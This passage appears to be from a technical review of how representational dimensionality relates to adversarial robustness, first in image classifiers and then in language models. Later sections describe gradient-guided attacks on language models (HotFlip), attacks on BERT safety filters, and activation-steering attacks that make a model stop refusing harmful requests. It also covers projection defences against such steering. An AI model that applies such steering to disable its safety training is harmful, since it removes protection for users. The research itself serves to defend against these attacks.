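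Low-rank weights can make a layer more vulnerable to attack without changing its average response to random noise. Suppose a layer has 100 inputs and a weight matrix with a Frobenius norm of 10. If all 100 singular values are 1, the layer never lengthens a change to its input. If four are 5 and the rest are zero, the norm is the same, but an attacker can choose a change along one of the four corresponding input directions, and the layer will make it five times as long. A random change has the same mean squared length after either matrix, because the stretching in four directions offsets the loss of the other 96.

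Barsbey and colleagues saw this mechanism in a network with one hidden layer of 400 units, trained on MNIST. As they lowered the rank, the attacks lined up more closely with the leading singular directions, and the changes they caused in the activations grew relative to the clean activations. Concentrating the weights in a few singular directions or units also made convolutional networks and transformers less robust to Auto-PGD, an attack that adjusts its own step size. It also reduced robustness under adversarial training, which agrees with the drop Goldblum and colleagues found.

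Low rank does not have to create a few dominant directions if the remaining singular values are nearly equal and not too large. *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses this idea to train low-rank networks with a penalty on the condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest. *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (2025) also recommends limiting the condition number. But doubling all the weights doubles a layer's response to a perturbation and leaves the condition number unchanged. Limiting the condition number therefore protects a network only if the overall size of the weights is also limited.

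## Comparing standard and adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training generates new attacks on a network at every step and trains the network to classify the attacked images correctly. It doesn't target dimensionality, so comparing an adversarially trained network with a standard one of the same architecture shows whether dimensionality changes as networks become more robust. In direct comparisons, adversarially trained networks have had slightly lower-dimensional activations. Other properties have changed more, including how far a perturbation moves the activations and which images a network assigns to a class with high confidence.

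### Activation spectra

*Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (Kong, Margalit and colleagues, 2022) compared the eigenspectra of activations on clean images. *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022) examined the directions in which small image alterations move the activations. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (Dapello, Feather and colleagues, 2021) measured how widely attacks spread the activations. All three papers used networks trained on ImageNet.

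| Study and network | Adversarial training | Layers | Measure | Robust network compared with standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues, ResNet-50 | L2 limit of 3 | Throughout the network | Power-law exponent, clean images | Slightly higher, so lower-dimensional |
| Kong and colleagues, ResNet-18 | L∞ limit of 0.5/255 | Throughout the network | Power-law exponent, clean images | Slightly higher, so lower-dimensional |
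| *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames*, ResNet50 | Several L2 limits | Five layers | Stable rank of changes from image alterations | Slightly lower, mostly in early layers |
| Dapello and colleagues, ResNet50 | L∞ limit of 4/255 | Pixels to last pooling layer | Width of the activations under FGSM | Stays stable instead of growing |

Kong and colleagues used 2,816 photographs and fitted the exponent to components 10 to 999 of each layer's eigenspectrum. The robust networks also had higher exponents when the fit covered components 1 to 1,000, and when the images had a different resolution. Dead units, which PGD training can produce, are unlikely to explain this difference because they add zeros at the end of the eigenspectrum, outside the fitted range if the layer has enough live units.

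All the exponents were still well below 1, where a small increase barely changes the number of components needed to explain 95% of the variance. In the earlier 1,000-unit example, raising the exponent from 0.5 to 1 lowers that number by only about a quarter but reduces the participation ratio by more than 90%. A study that reports only the 95% component fraction could therefore miss the effect.

Kong and colleagues suggest that robust networks respond less to fine detail in images, which tends to appear in the later components. To test this, they showed the networks stripes of varying fineness and recorded which ones each unit responded to most strongly. In the layer that best predicted the activity of neurons in monkey visual cortex, fewer units responded most strongly to very fine stripes in the robust networks than in the standard ones. This supports their explanation, but it doesn't show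 that sensitivity to fine detail made the standard networks vulnerable.

The exponent is much less useful for comparing networks of different designs. Across 40 networks, 14 of them trained for robustness, its correlation with accuracy under attack was 0.36, so the exponent accounted for about 13% of the variation in that accuracy. The correlation didn't hold when Kong and colleagues used a different regression method to choose the layer. Within a single design, the robust version still generally had the higher exponent.

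Nassar and colleagues' networks, by contrast, became more robust when a regularizer flattened their spectra. Their ordinary MNIST network had a spectrum steeper than 1/n, while Kong and colleagues' ordinary ImageNet networks had flatter ones. In both studies, the more robust network had an exponent closer to 1. An exponent of 1 could therefore be a good target, but the weak correlation across designs gives little reason to expect it to work in general.

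The stable rank in the second study is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Here it describes how many directions the activations move in when an image changes slightly, so it is closer to change dimensionality than to the dimensionality of clean activations. The study averaged it over 40 photographs and found that it fell slightly as adversarial training became stronger. Similarly, Leavitt and Morcos found that their networks that were more vulnerable to attack had higher change dimensionality, especially in early layers.

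These comparisons can also depend on how researchers treat convolutional maps. *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (2023) tested whether a network's effective dimensionality is related to how well its activations predict responses in visual cortex. The relationship was fairly strong when the calculation averaged each map to one number, but not when it used every position. Researchers should therefore use both methods to check a small difference between standard and robust networks.

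### How far perturbations move the activations

Dapello and colleagues took 100 images and made 50 attacked versions of each, using FGSM from random starting points with ε = 8/255. In any layer, the activations for one image's attacked versions form a cloud of 50 points. They measured its width,

width = R · √D

where R is the cloud's radius and D its dimension. Both are calculated from the parts of the cloud that matter most for separating it from other clouds with a flat boundary. In the standard ResNet50, the clouds became wider as they passed through the layers. In the adversarially trained one, their width stayed roughly constant. Random perturbations gave similar results, so the robust network dampens small changes in general, not only attacks.

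Width doesn't show whether the clouds differ in size or in dimension. A cloud with radius 2 and dimension 9 has the same width as one with radius 3 and dimension 4. A cloud of 50 points can span at most 49 directions, even if attacks could reach more. Dapello and colleagues plotted the number of components needed for 90% of the variance in each layer, but they based their conclusions on width and on how easily a flat boundary separates the clouds.

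VOneResNet50 gains robustness without adversarial training. It replaces the first layers of a ResNet50 with a model of the visual cortex that adds random noise to its activations. It resisted small attacks better than the standard network, but its clouds were wider. In a smaller version for CIFAR-10, more noise increased the radius and dimension of the clouds. It also lowered accuracy on clean images, while accuracy under attack was highest at an intermediate noise level.

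Dapello and colleagues argue that noise hides small attacks. If the noise spreads an image's activations over a wide region, and the later layers have learned to classify that whole region correctly, a small attack usually leaves the activations inside it. So a network can become more robust while its activations become higher-dimensional. Noise can also mask the gradients that attacks rely on, so they averaged the gradient over several noise samples at each attack step. Adding more steps made the attacks more effective, as expected if the gradients are informative.

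A smaller response to perturbations may be enough to explain why adversarially trained networks are robust. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) found that adversarial training greatly reduced the singular values of the Jacobian, which determine how much a network stretches small input changes. Networks trained in the same study with a direct penalty on this stretching at the training images were as robust as the adversarially trained ones. Shrinking all the activation changes equally can give a network this kind of protection without affecting the dimensionality of those changes.

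Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, also measured how far attacks move activations, but they found that this could rank defences in the opposite order from robust accuracy. They trained 48 small, fully connected networks on 1,000 MNIST digits. Three networks saw only clean images, and the other 45 covered three kinds of adversarial training at five strengths, with three random seeds each. For the last hidden layer, which has 64 units, they recorded two main quantities:

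- the average distance between an image's clean and attacked activations, divided by the typical distance between two clean images;
- the share of attacked images whose clean original was still among their ten nearest clean neighbours.

Neither is a measure of dimensionality.

The three training attacks each take one step along the gradient but scale it differently. FGSM moves every pixel by ε. The L2 attack scales the gradient to a fixed length. The third, which Ismalej and colleagues call the L∞ attack, divides the gradient by its largest entry, so usually only one pixel moves by the full ε. At the highest strength, this attack's perturbations were on average about a quarter as long as FGSM's.

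When Ismalej and colleagues tested each network on the attack it had trained on, the L∞-trained networks lost the least accuracy. But at the three highest attack strengths, their activations moved further than those of the other two kinds of defended network and kept fewer of their original neighbours. The table shows accuracy at the highest strength for every combination of training and attack.

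| Training | FGSM attack | L2 attack | L∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 3.8% | 9.2% | 51.4% |
| FGSM | 53.3% | 38.9% | 75.6% |
| L2 | 48.5% | 49.9% | 75.8% |
| L∞ | 19.2% | 24.8% | 74.1% |

The L∞-trained networks look best only because they were tested against the weakest attack, under which even the undefended networks kept 51.4% accuracy. In every column, L∞ training is the least effective of the three defences, which matches the activation measurements. The disagreement between accuracy and geometry therefore comes mainly from testing each defence against a different attack, as Ismalej and colleagues acknowledge.

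The neighbour measurements also depend heavily on the space where they are made. Ismalej and colleagues first compressed the 64 activations to three coordinates with M-PHATE, a method for visualising high-dimensional data. For the undefended networks under the second-strongest FGSM attack, only 24.7% of attacked images kept their clean original among their ten nearest neighbours in the compressed space. In the original 64 dimensions, 87.4% did, so most of the apparent disruption was absent from the activations.

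### Effective rank as a guide during adversarial training

The studies above measured networks after training. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPE*, used the spectrum of attacked activations during adversarial training to decide where a network should grow. They started with a narrow ResNet-18, whose eight blocks each had a quarter of the usual number of hidden channels. At regular intervals, they generated attacks on CIFAR-10 images and gave each block a score:

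score = effective rank of the block's output / number of hidden channels in the block

Ye and colleagues then increased the number of hidden channels in the highest-scoring block by about 15%. They set the new channels' outgoing weights to zero so that the added channels didn't immediately change the network's outputs. They interpret a high score as a sign that a block carries many directions of variation with little capacity.

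The table shows accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with ε = 8/255. "Stabilised" networks also had an extra loss term that makes training less sensitive to small changes in the weights.

| Training | Parameters relative to ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 1.000 | 82.74% | 51.70% |
| Growth guided by the score | 0.748 | 82.82% | 53.28% |
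| Stabilised, no growth | 1.000 | 81.71% | 56.05% |
| Stabilised, growth in a fixed order | 1.000 | 82.51% | 56.52% |
| Stabilised, growth guided by the score | 0.786 | 82.43% | 56.94% |

Stabilisation alone accounts for 4.35 of the 5.24 points gained by the full method. Replacing the fixed growth order with the score adds only 0.42 points, less than the sampling error of about half a point. The saving in parameters is clearer, since the guided network is about a fifth smaller and needs almost the same amount of computation.

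That saving may come partly from how the score works. A batch of 128 images limits the effective rank to 127. A late block with 512 output channels and 128 hidden ones can therefore score at most about 1, while an early block with 64 output channels and 16 hidden ones can score up to 4. This favours early blocks, which have few weights but apply them at many positions. A rule that simply grows early blocks first would be a useful control.

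Ye and colleagues didn't compare the effective rank of robust and standard networks, so their results don't show that either a high or a low rank helps. They also say they still need to test the method against stronger attacks such as AutoAttack.

### The images a network assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues found much larger differences between standard and robust networks, but they measured sets of input images rather than activations. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 90%. This set can include images that are unrecognizable to people, and they hypothesize that its high dimensionality makes networks vulnerable to attack.

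Nobody can list all these images, so Salvatore and colleagues searched for examples:

1. Choose every pixel value at random between 0 and 1, which gives an image of pure noise.
2. Change the pixels in the direction that raises the log-probability of the chosen class.
3. Clip any value that has left the range from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the probability exceeds 90%.

They did this for up to a million random starting images per class and computed the participation ratio of the results. The value of about 3,060 mentioned earlier came from a standard CIFAR-10 network with a robust accuracy of 0%. For the most robust networks the ratio was about 250, still far above the 10 or so for real photographs of one class. Across 18 networks from RobustBench, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower participation ratios. TwoNN estimates showed the same trend.

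The relationship between robust accuracy and participation ratio is far from linear. One network with a robust accuracy of 43.2% had a participation ratio of 3,016 for frogs, almost as high as in the standard network, although its robust accuracy was much better. Its lowest ratio was 1,397, for dogs. In a network with a robust accuracy of 71.1%, the ratio for deer was only 80. Some of the images found for this network's lowest-dimensional classes looked recognisably like deer, dogs and horses, whereas those from the standard network looked like noise.

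The pattern also held on ImageNet. Salvatore and colleagues used a threshold of 80% there and included only networks with at least 70% clean accuracy, so differences in clean accuracy are less likely to explain the result. A standard ResNet-50 had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528 pixel values, compared with about 20 for photographs.

### The ellipsoid argument

To explain why a high-dimensional set might make a network fragile, Salvatore and colleagues consider a simple model in which the set is a filled ellipsoid. The ellipsoid extends in d of the D directions in image space and has a random centre. Its expected squared distance from a random image is approximately

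(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. A random pixel value between 0 and 1 has variance 1/12, so the difference between two of them has variance 1/6. In each of the D − d missing directions, no point of the ellipsoid can be any closer to the image, and the full 1/6 remains. In the other d directions, the image is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part of this distance that lies outside the ellipsoid counts.

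For CIFAR-10, D is 3,072, so the first term is about 470 when d = 250 but only 2 when d = 3,060. Salvatore and colleagues drew the semi-axes at random between 6 and 30, which makes R about 19. The second term is then zero for d = 250 and about 11 for d = 3,060. The resulting estimate of the distance is too low in high dimensions because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. In their simulations, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

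A squared distance of 50 is still too large to explain ordinary adversarial examples. An attack that changes each of 3,072 values by at most 8/255 has a squared length of at most about 3. The model explains why distance should fall as dimension rises, but not why real networks fail after such small changes. Those failures depend on the set's size, shape and position as well as its dimension. For example, a ball of radius 0.01 has full dimension but is still far from almost every image.

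Salvatore and colleagues also measured how far their searches moved in real networks. The squared distance was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets and approached zero for the highest-dimensional ones. Searches that started from photographs of other classes moved slightly less far than searches that started from noise, and the two sets of distances were strongly correlated. The measured distances are upper limits, because a search may not find the nearest image in the set.

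### Correlation and cause

The search method probably produces part of the correlation between dimensionality and distance. Each search starts from random noise and stops as soon as the network is confident. If a tiny change is enough, the final image is almost identical to the starting noise, and the participation ratio mostly measures that noise. A million images of uniform noise, with no search, would have a measured participation ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly the value for the standard network. The eigenvalues for standard networks also cluster around 0.1, close to the noise variance of 1/12 per pixel.

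If the searches had started from photographs, a network that needs only tiny changes would have produced near-photographs, with a much lower participation ratio. The high value does mean that a standard network's set passes close to almost any noise image, but this is already a form of vulnerability to small changes. We should therefore expect the participation ratio to correlate with robust accuracy, which makes the correlation weaker evidence for a separate cause than it first appears.

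Using the same confidence threshold for both kinds of network creates another problem, because robust networks are usually less confident. They usually assign a probability of 60–70% to the correct class of CIFAR-10 photographs they classify correctly, while standard networks often assign 95% or more. A threshold of 90% therefore includes most photographs for a standard network but excludes most of them for a robust one. In a network with two classes, multiplying the logits by 3.5 would raise a probability of 65% to about 90%. This would enlarge the set without changing any predicted class or the true robust accuracy. Researchers could check for this effect by setting each network's threshold to include the same share of real photographs.

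The 18 networks also differ in design, training data and training method. Adversarial training could make a network more robust by reducing its response to small changes, and the lower dimensionality could follow from that. Salvatore and colleagues note that none of the networks was trained to reduce the dimensionality of these sets. This makes the correlation more interesting, but it also means that nobody has varied the dimensionality directly. Training networks with a penalty on this dimensionality and testing them with AutoAttack would give more convincing evidence.

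*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper with two of the same authors, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that more accurate networks, and those more robust to corrupted data, have higher-dimensional class regions. The researchers took random flat slices of image space through a training image and searched each slice for an image that the network confidently assigned to a given class. Two flat sets usually meet if their dimensions add up to at least D, the dimension of image space. So if searches start to succeed in slices of dimension d*, the class region has an effective dimension of about D − d*. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, all ten class regions had an effective dimension above 3,000.

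The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they use different measures of dimension and different kinds of robustness. Their results resemble Leavitt and Morcos's finding that networks with higher-dimensional activations were more robust to corruptions and less robust to attacks. However, Fort and colleagues' more robust networks were also more accurate in general, and a more confident network may reach the required probability in a smaller slice. Measuring both kinds of dimension and both kinds of robustness in the same networks would show whether the resemblance is a coincidence.

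### The Hessian measure

Khachaturov and Mullins report a similar negative relationship for the Hessian-based measure, N_eff, which counts the directions in which changing a network's parameters sharply changes its loss. They computed N_eff on test images for several families of standard networks, including ResNet, ShuffleNetV2 and YOLOv8 on ImageNet, and ResNet, MobileNetV2, RepVGG, ShuffleNetV2 and VGG on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They then divided each network's accuracy under PGD, AutoAttack and Gaussian noise by its clean accuracy.

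Networks with a lower N_eff generally kept more of their accuracy. The main exceptions were ResNet on ImageNet and VGG on the CIFAR datasets, and some VGG networks became more robust to PGD as N_eff rose. Network size complicates these comparisons because larger networks had a lower N_eff in most families and also tended to be somewhat more robust than smaller networks in the same family.

Khachaturov and Mullins also compared standard and adversarial training for ResNet18 and two wider residual networks. Almost every form of adversarial training lowered N_eff. A straight line fitted the relationship between N_eff and robustness well, with an R² of at least 0.73 for each architecture, but only after they removed outliers, which were mainly poorly trained networks. For each decrease of 10 in N_eff, the share of accuracy that networks kept under attack was about 5.5 percentage points higher.

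Some training methods lower N_eff almost by design. Adversarial weight perturbation changes the weights in the most harmful direction during training, which pushes the network towards parameters where the loss is flatter. Flatter loss means smaller Hessian eigenvalues and so a lower N_eff. In the three designs, networks trained with this method had an N_eff 19% to 24% below the baseline on average, and extra training data increased the reduction to between 29% and 31%. The extra data could also have improved robustness in other ways. Khachaturov and Mullins say their results don't establish a causal relationship.

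## Dimensionality and robustness in language models

Most experiments on dimensionality and robustness use images, where each input can supply one row of the activation matrix and the row for a perturbed image corresponds to the row for the original. Text is harder to work with because a language model splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every layer produces a separate activation vector for each token. Researchers have to decide what counts as a row, check that the rows for two versions of a text correspond, and deal with a few activations that are far larger than the rest.

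### Tokens or sequences as rows

With one row per token, 300 passages of 128 tokens give 38,400 rows. This is far more than the 768 units at each layer's output in the smallest GPT-2 model, so the number of rows doesn't limit the number of components. But tokens from the same passage aren't independent samples, just as neighbouring positions in an image aren't. With one row per passage, the same data give 300 rows and at most 299 components.

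Researchers get one row per passage by either averaging activations over the tokens or using only the last token, whose activations can reflect everything before it. *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark of human judgments about harmful prompts, averages the final-layer activations of the model Qwen3-4B over each prompt. The first 119 components explain 95% of the variance between prompts. Averaging removes the variation within a prompt, so a matrix with one row per token could require a very different number of components.

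*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) uses one row per tool, an external function that the model can call, and averages two or three example requests for each. The number of components needed to explain 90% of the variance can't exceed the number of tools minus one, so the paper compares it with the number needed for random points. With ten tools, random vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions would need all nine components. A count of nine would therefore reflect only the number of tools, while a count of four would be low by comparison.

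A low component count may also apply only to the kind of variation the researcher put into the inputs. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) collected activations while models played different roles and summarised them in 377 to 463 role vectors per model. Between 4 and 19 components explained 70% of the variance among these vectors. On ordinary chat responses, the components of this "persona space" explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance.

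### Edits that break token pairs

A typing error can split one token into three, which moves every later token two places along. Subtracting row 50 of one version's activation matrix from row 50 of the other's then compares two different words, which has the same effect as pairing images with the wrong originals. Cutting both versions to the same length makes the matrices the same shape but doesn't realign the tokens.

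Replacing one token with another avoids this problem. Shuffling tokens also keeps their number the same, but positions in the shuffled stretch now hold different tokens, so the researcher has to choose whether to match rows by position or by token. For edits that change the number of tokens, the researcher can match only the unedited words, using their places in the original text, or use one row per passage.

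GPT-2 and similar models process text from left to right, so an edit can't affect the activations of earlier tokens. Changing the 100th token of a 128-token passage can change only the last 29 rows of activations. The average change per row therefore depends on where the edit falls as well as on how much it disrupts the model.

### A few very large activations

Some units in language models take very large values at a few tokens, often the first one. Suppose 99 of a layer's 100 units are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. The remaining unit's activation is 1,000 at the first token of every 128-token passage and 0 everywhere else, so its variance is about 7,750.

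| Rows included | Share of the first component | 95% component count | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 98.7% | 1 | 1.03 |
| All except the first token | 1.0% | 95 | 99 |

One row in 128 therefore reduces the count from 95 to 1. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports the same effect in real models. In the middle layers it studied, the first component held 70% to 99.9% of the variance. The table shows this share for four models.

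| Model | All tokens | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.66% | 3.89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.59% | 2.85% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.65% | 91.60% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.87% | 99.68% |

When every token is included, a single component explains at least 95% of the variance in all four models. Leaving out the first position removes this effect in GPT-2 and Llama but barely changes the result in Qwen. The effect also varies with depth. In the small model Pythia-160M, the first component's share of the variance rises from 5% in the token embeddings to 93% a few layers later, then falls to 6% after the final normalisation. A graph of the component count by layer would therefore dip sharply in the middle, even if the rest of the variance were spread the same way in every layer.

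The large component affects the model's predictions, even if it carries little information about the text. When Delisle and Tan replaced its value with the overall average, GPT-2's prediction loss rose from 3.93 to 4.73. When they used the average for the same token position instead, the loss stayed at 3.93. GPT-2's predictions therefore depend on the large value being at the right position, but that value hardly has to vary between texts. In Qwen-2.5-7B, even the position average raised the loss from 2.58 to 4.44.

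The difference matrix may partly avoid this problem. In GPT-2, the first token's activations can't change unless the edit alters that token, so subtraction usually cancels them. But in a model with very large activations at later positions, an edit that creates or removes such an activation could still determine the count. Reporting the count with and without the highest-variance units would show whether this happens.

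### Six ways to perturb a text

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, tested six perturbations on 300 sequences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They used four sizes of GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives results for the smallest GPT-2 at a perturbation rate of 30%. Loss is the average negative log-probability of each next token. Output change is the edit distance between the texts generated from the clean and perturbed inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

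| Perturbation | Same number of tokens? | Loss | Output change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 3.92 | 0 |
| Random characters | Not always | 7.21 | 0.88 |
| Keyboard typos | Not always | 7.19 | 0.80 |
| Random tokens | Yes | 8.57 | 0.58 |
| Random words | Not always | 7.38 | 0.57 |
| Synonyms | Not always | 5.43 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled tokens | Yes | 6.02 | 0.39 |

Chan and colleagues then estimated the intrinsic dimension of each layer with TwoNN, using one point per token, and subtracted the clean estimate from the perturbed one. At higher perturbation rates, random characters and typos lowered the estimate in GPT-2's early layers, while random tokens raised it more than any other perturbation. Both kinds of perturbation made the model's predictions much worse, so the direction of the change in dimension doesn't show whether a perturbation is harmful.

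Differences in token variety could explain these results, even if the model processes the tokens in the same way. Character errors break words into short fragments, many of which recur, so the early-layer activations may form tighter groups. Tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary are more varied than the common words they replace. Measuring the dimension of the token embeddings, before the first layer, would show how much of the change is already present in the input.

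The same choice of tokens may inflate the loss. No model can predict a uniformly random token, so with GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, the average loss on such tokens is at least 10.8. If the loss includes the replacement tokens, as Chan and colleagues' formula suggests, those tokens contribute at least 3.2 of the 8.57 in the table.

The difference between two intrinsic dimensions and the dimensionality of a difference matrix measure different things. If a perturbation only swapped activation vectors between positions, the set of points and its intrinsic dimension would stay the same, but nearly every row of the difference matrix could contain a large change. Unlike subtraction, TwoNN doesn't need paired rows, so it isn't affected when retokenization breaks the pairing.

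Pairing does affect another measurement by Chan and colleagues, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores the similarity of two activation matrices from 0 to 1. Before computing it, they removed the five highest-variance units and cut every input to 128 tokens. They acknowledge that the low CKA scores for typos and random characters reflect both real changes in the activations and mismatched tokens.

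The comparison between GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 gives another reason not to treat changes in intrinsic dimension as a measure of robustness. Replacing random tokens or words changed the estimated dimension more in GPT-2 than in Qwen2.5, but raised GPT-2's loss less. The two model families tokenize text differently, so their losses aren't strictly comparable, but the results provide no evidence that the model with the larger change in dimension is more fragile.

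### Gradient-guided and random substitutions

Chan and colleagues also compared random token substitutions with HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose replacements that raise the loss. For every token HotFlip changed, the control put a random token at the same position, so the number and location of the edits matched. Most comparisons of attacks and corruptions control for less.

HotFlip caused a higher average loss and a larger output change than the control in all six models, at both the 5% and 30% rates. In the smallest GPT-2 at 30%, the loss was 11.03 with HotFlip and 8.52 with the control. HotFlip also lowered CKA further and raised the TwoNN estimate more, but Chan and colleagues report these internal comparisons only for GPT-2.

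This is similar to Leavitt and Morcos's finding that attacks on images caused higher-dimensional changes than corruptions did, but the two studies measured different quantities. The choice of replacement tokens matters in GPT-2, but HotFlip may have raised the dimension only because it disturbed the activations more, in which case any equally large disturbance would do the same. Random substitution at a 50% rate gave a loss of 10.24, close to HotFlip's at 30%, so comparing the intrinsic dimensions of those two conditions would be a useful test.

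### Paired changes in larger models

Researchers have rarely counted the components of paired activation changes in large language models. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) comes close. It uses models including Qwen3-235B and Llama-4 to compare prompts with and without modifications intended to affect six properties, such as the model's sense that someone is evaluating it. It then applies PCA to the average activation difference for each property.

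The six average differences lie mostly along one direction, which the paper interprets as a shared signal that the prompt has been modified. This direction explains 68.0% of the variance in Llama-4 and more in the other models. In a study of attacks, the leading direction might likewise reflect the presence of any edit. Harmless edits of the same length as the attacks would be a suitable control.

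Six averages can't show how much the changes vary from prompt to prompt, and they can have at most six components. Centring removes anything that all six differences share equally, so the shared first component must come either from an uncentred calculation or from a signal whose strength varies between properties.

### Intrinsic dimension and adversarial training

Adversarial training makes image classifiers much more robust but lowers their clean accuracy. In encoder models such as BERT, which read a whole text at once and are often used as classifiers, it improves robustness less but lowers clean accuracy little or not at all. Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*, attribute this difference to the intrinsic dimension of the models' layers.

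Altinisik and colleagues base their explanation on the idea that a layer's clean activations lie near a low-dimensional surface, or manifold. An on-manifold attack moves an activation along this surface, to a point where a clean activation could lie. An off-manifold attack moves it away from the surface. They argue that training with off-manifold attacks mainly improves robustness, while training with on-manifold attacks mainly improves clean accuracy. If the surface has few dimensions compared with the layer's width, most directions lead away from it, so attacks are more likely to be off-manifold.

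In *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*, an earlier version of the paper, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024) divided each layer's TwoNN estimate of intrinsic dimension by the layer's width in eight models. This scaled dimension rose with depth in three image classifiers and in three decoder models (including LLaMA-2), which generate text one token at a time. It fell with depth in the encoders BERT and RoBERTa. To measure how far attacks moved activations off the surface, they projected the attacked activations onto the leading principal components of the clean ones and recorded the size of the remainder. The remainder was generally larger where the scaled dimension was lower.

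Adversarial training usually perturbs the input or the first layer. Altinisik and colleagues argue that this produces off-manifold attacks in image classifiers and on-manifold attacks in encoders. Their method, SMAAT, instead perturbs the layer with the lowest intrinsic dimension, choosing the deepest one if there is a tie.

In BERT and RoBERTa, SMAAT selects the last layer. It perturbs the vector that summarises the text just before the classifier, keeps all earlier layers fixed and trains only what follows. The table shows BERT's clean accuracy and its average accuracy under three word-replacement attacks. FreeLB++ is an existing method that perturbs the first layer.

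| Training | AG News, clean / attacked | IMDB, clean / attacked | Yelp, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% / 34.2% | 92.2% / 8.7% | 97.0% / 8.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% / 47.1% | 93.2% / 32.6% | 95.6% / 10.6% |
| SMAAT | 94.6% / 73.5% | 92.2% / 67.4% | 97.0% / 75.9% |

SMAAT also requires much less computation than standard adversarial training, because the attack needs gradients only from the end of the network. The 2024 version of the paper gives SMAAT's GPU time as 25–33% of the standard method's, but the 2025 abstract describes a reduction of 25–33%. The 2024 version also reports that training was about three times faster on average, which is consistent with the 2024 figure but not the 2025 one.

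### Does intrinsic dimension explain the results?

The best evidence for the explanation comes from varying which layer adversarial training perturbs. As Altinisik and colleagues moved the perturbation deeper in BERT, robustness on Yelp rose and clean accuracy stayed about the same. In an image transformer and in LLaMA-2, training on last-layer perturbations did no better than ordinary training. Altinisik and colleagues also report the expected relationship from layer-by-layer training of LLaMA-2, BERT and the image classifier VGG. Perturbing late layers therefore helps only some models, and intrinsic dimension correctly predicts which ones.

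However, the encoders differ from the other models in many ways besides intrinsic dimension. Within BERT, the dimension falls steadily with depth, so any property that changes steadily with depth would predict the same ranking of layers. Testing an encoder whose dimension is lowest in a middle layer would separate these possibilities, as would training two copies of one model to have different dimensions at the same layer.

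The decoder measurements have another problem. Altinisik and colleagues estimated the clean surface from HelpSteer, a dataset of general requests, but attacked a separate set of harmful prompts, which might lie far from that surface even without an attack. Comparing each attacked prompt with its own clean version would isolate the effect of the attack.

The selection rule also doesn't quite match the theory. The theory concerns intrinsic dimension relative to width, but the published formula compares unscaled dimensions. This makes no difference in BERT, where every layer has the same width. In a convolutional network, the unscaled dimension often rises and then falls, so the formula could select a late layer when the theory implies an early one.

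SMAAT's gains may also be partly specific to the attacks in the table. Word-replacement attacks typically use the classifier's output probabilities to decide which words to change, so a classifier with uninformative probabilities can make the search fail without being robust. AdvGLUE is a benchmark of ready-made attacks, so it doesn't depend on such a search. SMAAT raised average accuracy on AdvGLUE from 39.5% to 45.1% for BERT and from 27.5% to 39.6% for RoBERTa. These gains are much smaller than those in the table, though the tasks also differ. Running SMAAT on texts from successful attacks on ordinary BERT would directly test whether its gains depend on the search.

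SMAAT's results for safety filters, which classify prompts as harmful or harmless, vary by model even though it uses the same layer in each. On the HH-RLHF dataset, SMAAT raised the share of attacked harmful prompts that the filter caught from 0.3% to 96.8% with RoBERTa, but only from 26.4% to 51.6% with BERT. FreeLB++ reached 48.5% with BERT, so moving the perturbation to the lowest-dimensional layer added about three points for that model.

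### Projection as a safety defence

Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, propose lowering the dimension of a model's representations to protect its safety training. They consider an attacker with access to the model's weights who changes its internal activations, rather than its input, so that it stops refusing harmful requests. The attack works because activations for harmful and harmless requests differ largely along one direction. Teo and colleagues argue that wide models are more likely to represent abstract concepts this way, which makes these models easier to steer.

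They support this with a bound on how flexibly a linear classifier can fit N examples in D dimensions, which grows as √(D/N). Halving D lowers the bound by about 29%. But the bound describes flexibility in general, so lowering it doesn't necessarily make a particular concept harder to separate. That depends on which directions the projection keeps. For example, projecting every activation onto the single direction that separates harmful from harmless requests would reduce D to 1 and leave the two groups as separate as before.

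Teo and colleagues tested two defences, each combined with extra safety training:

- A random projection that roughly preserves distances. They apply it in one attention head per layer, to the vectors that determine which tokens the head draws information from.
- A bottleneck, which passes all of one layer's activations through a narrower layer. In the three models they tested, it had between 1,536 and 2,048 dimensions.

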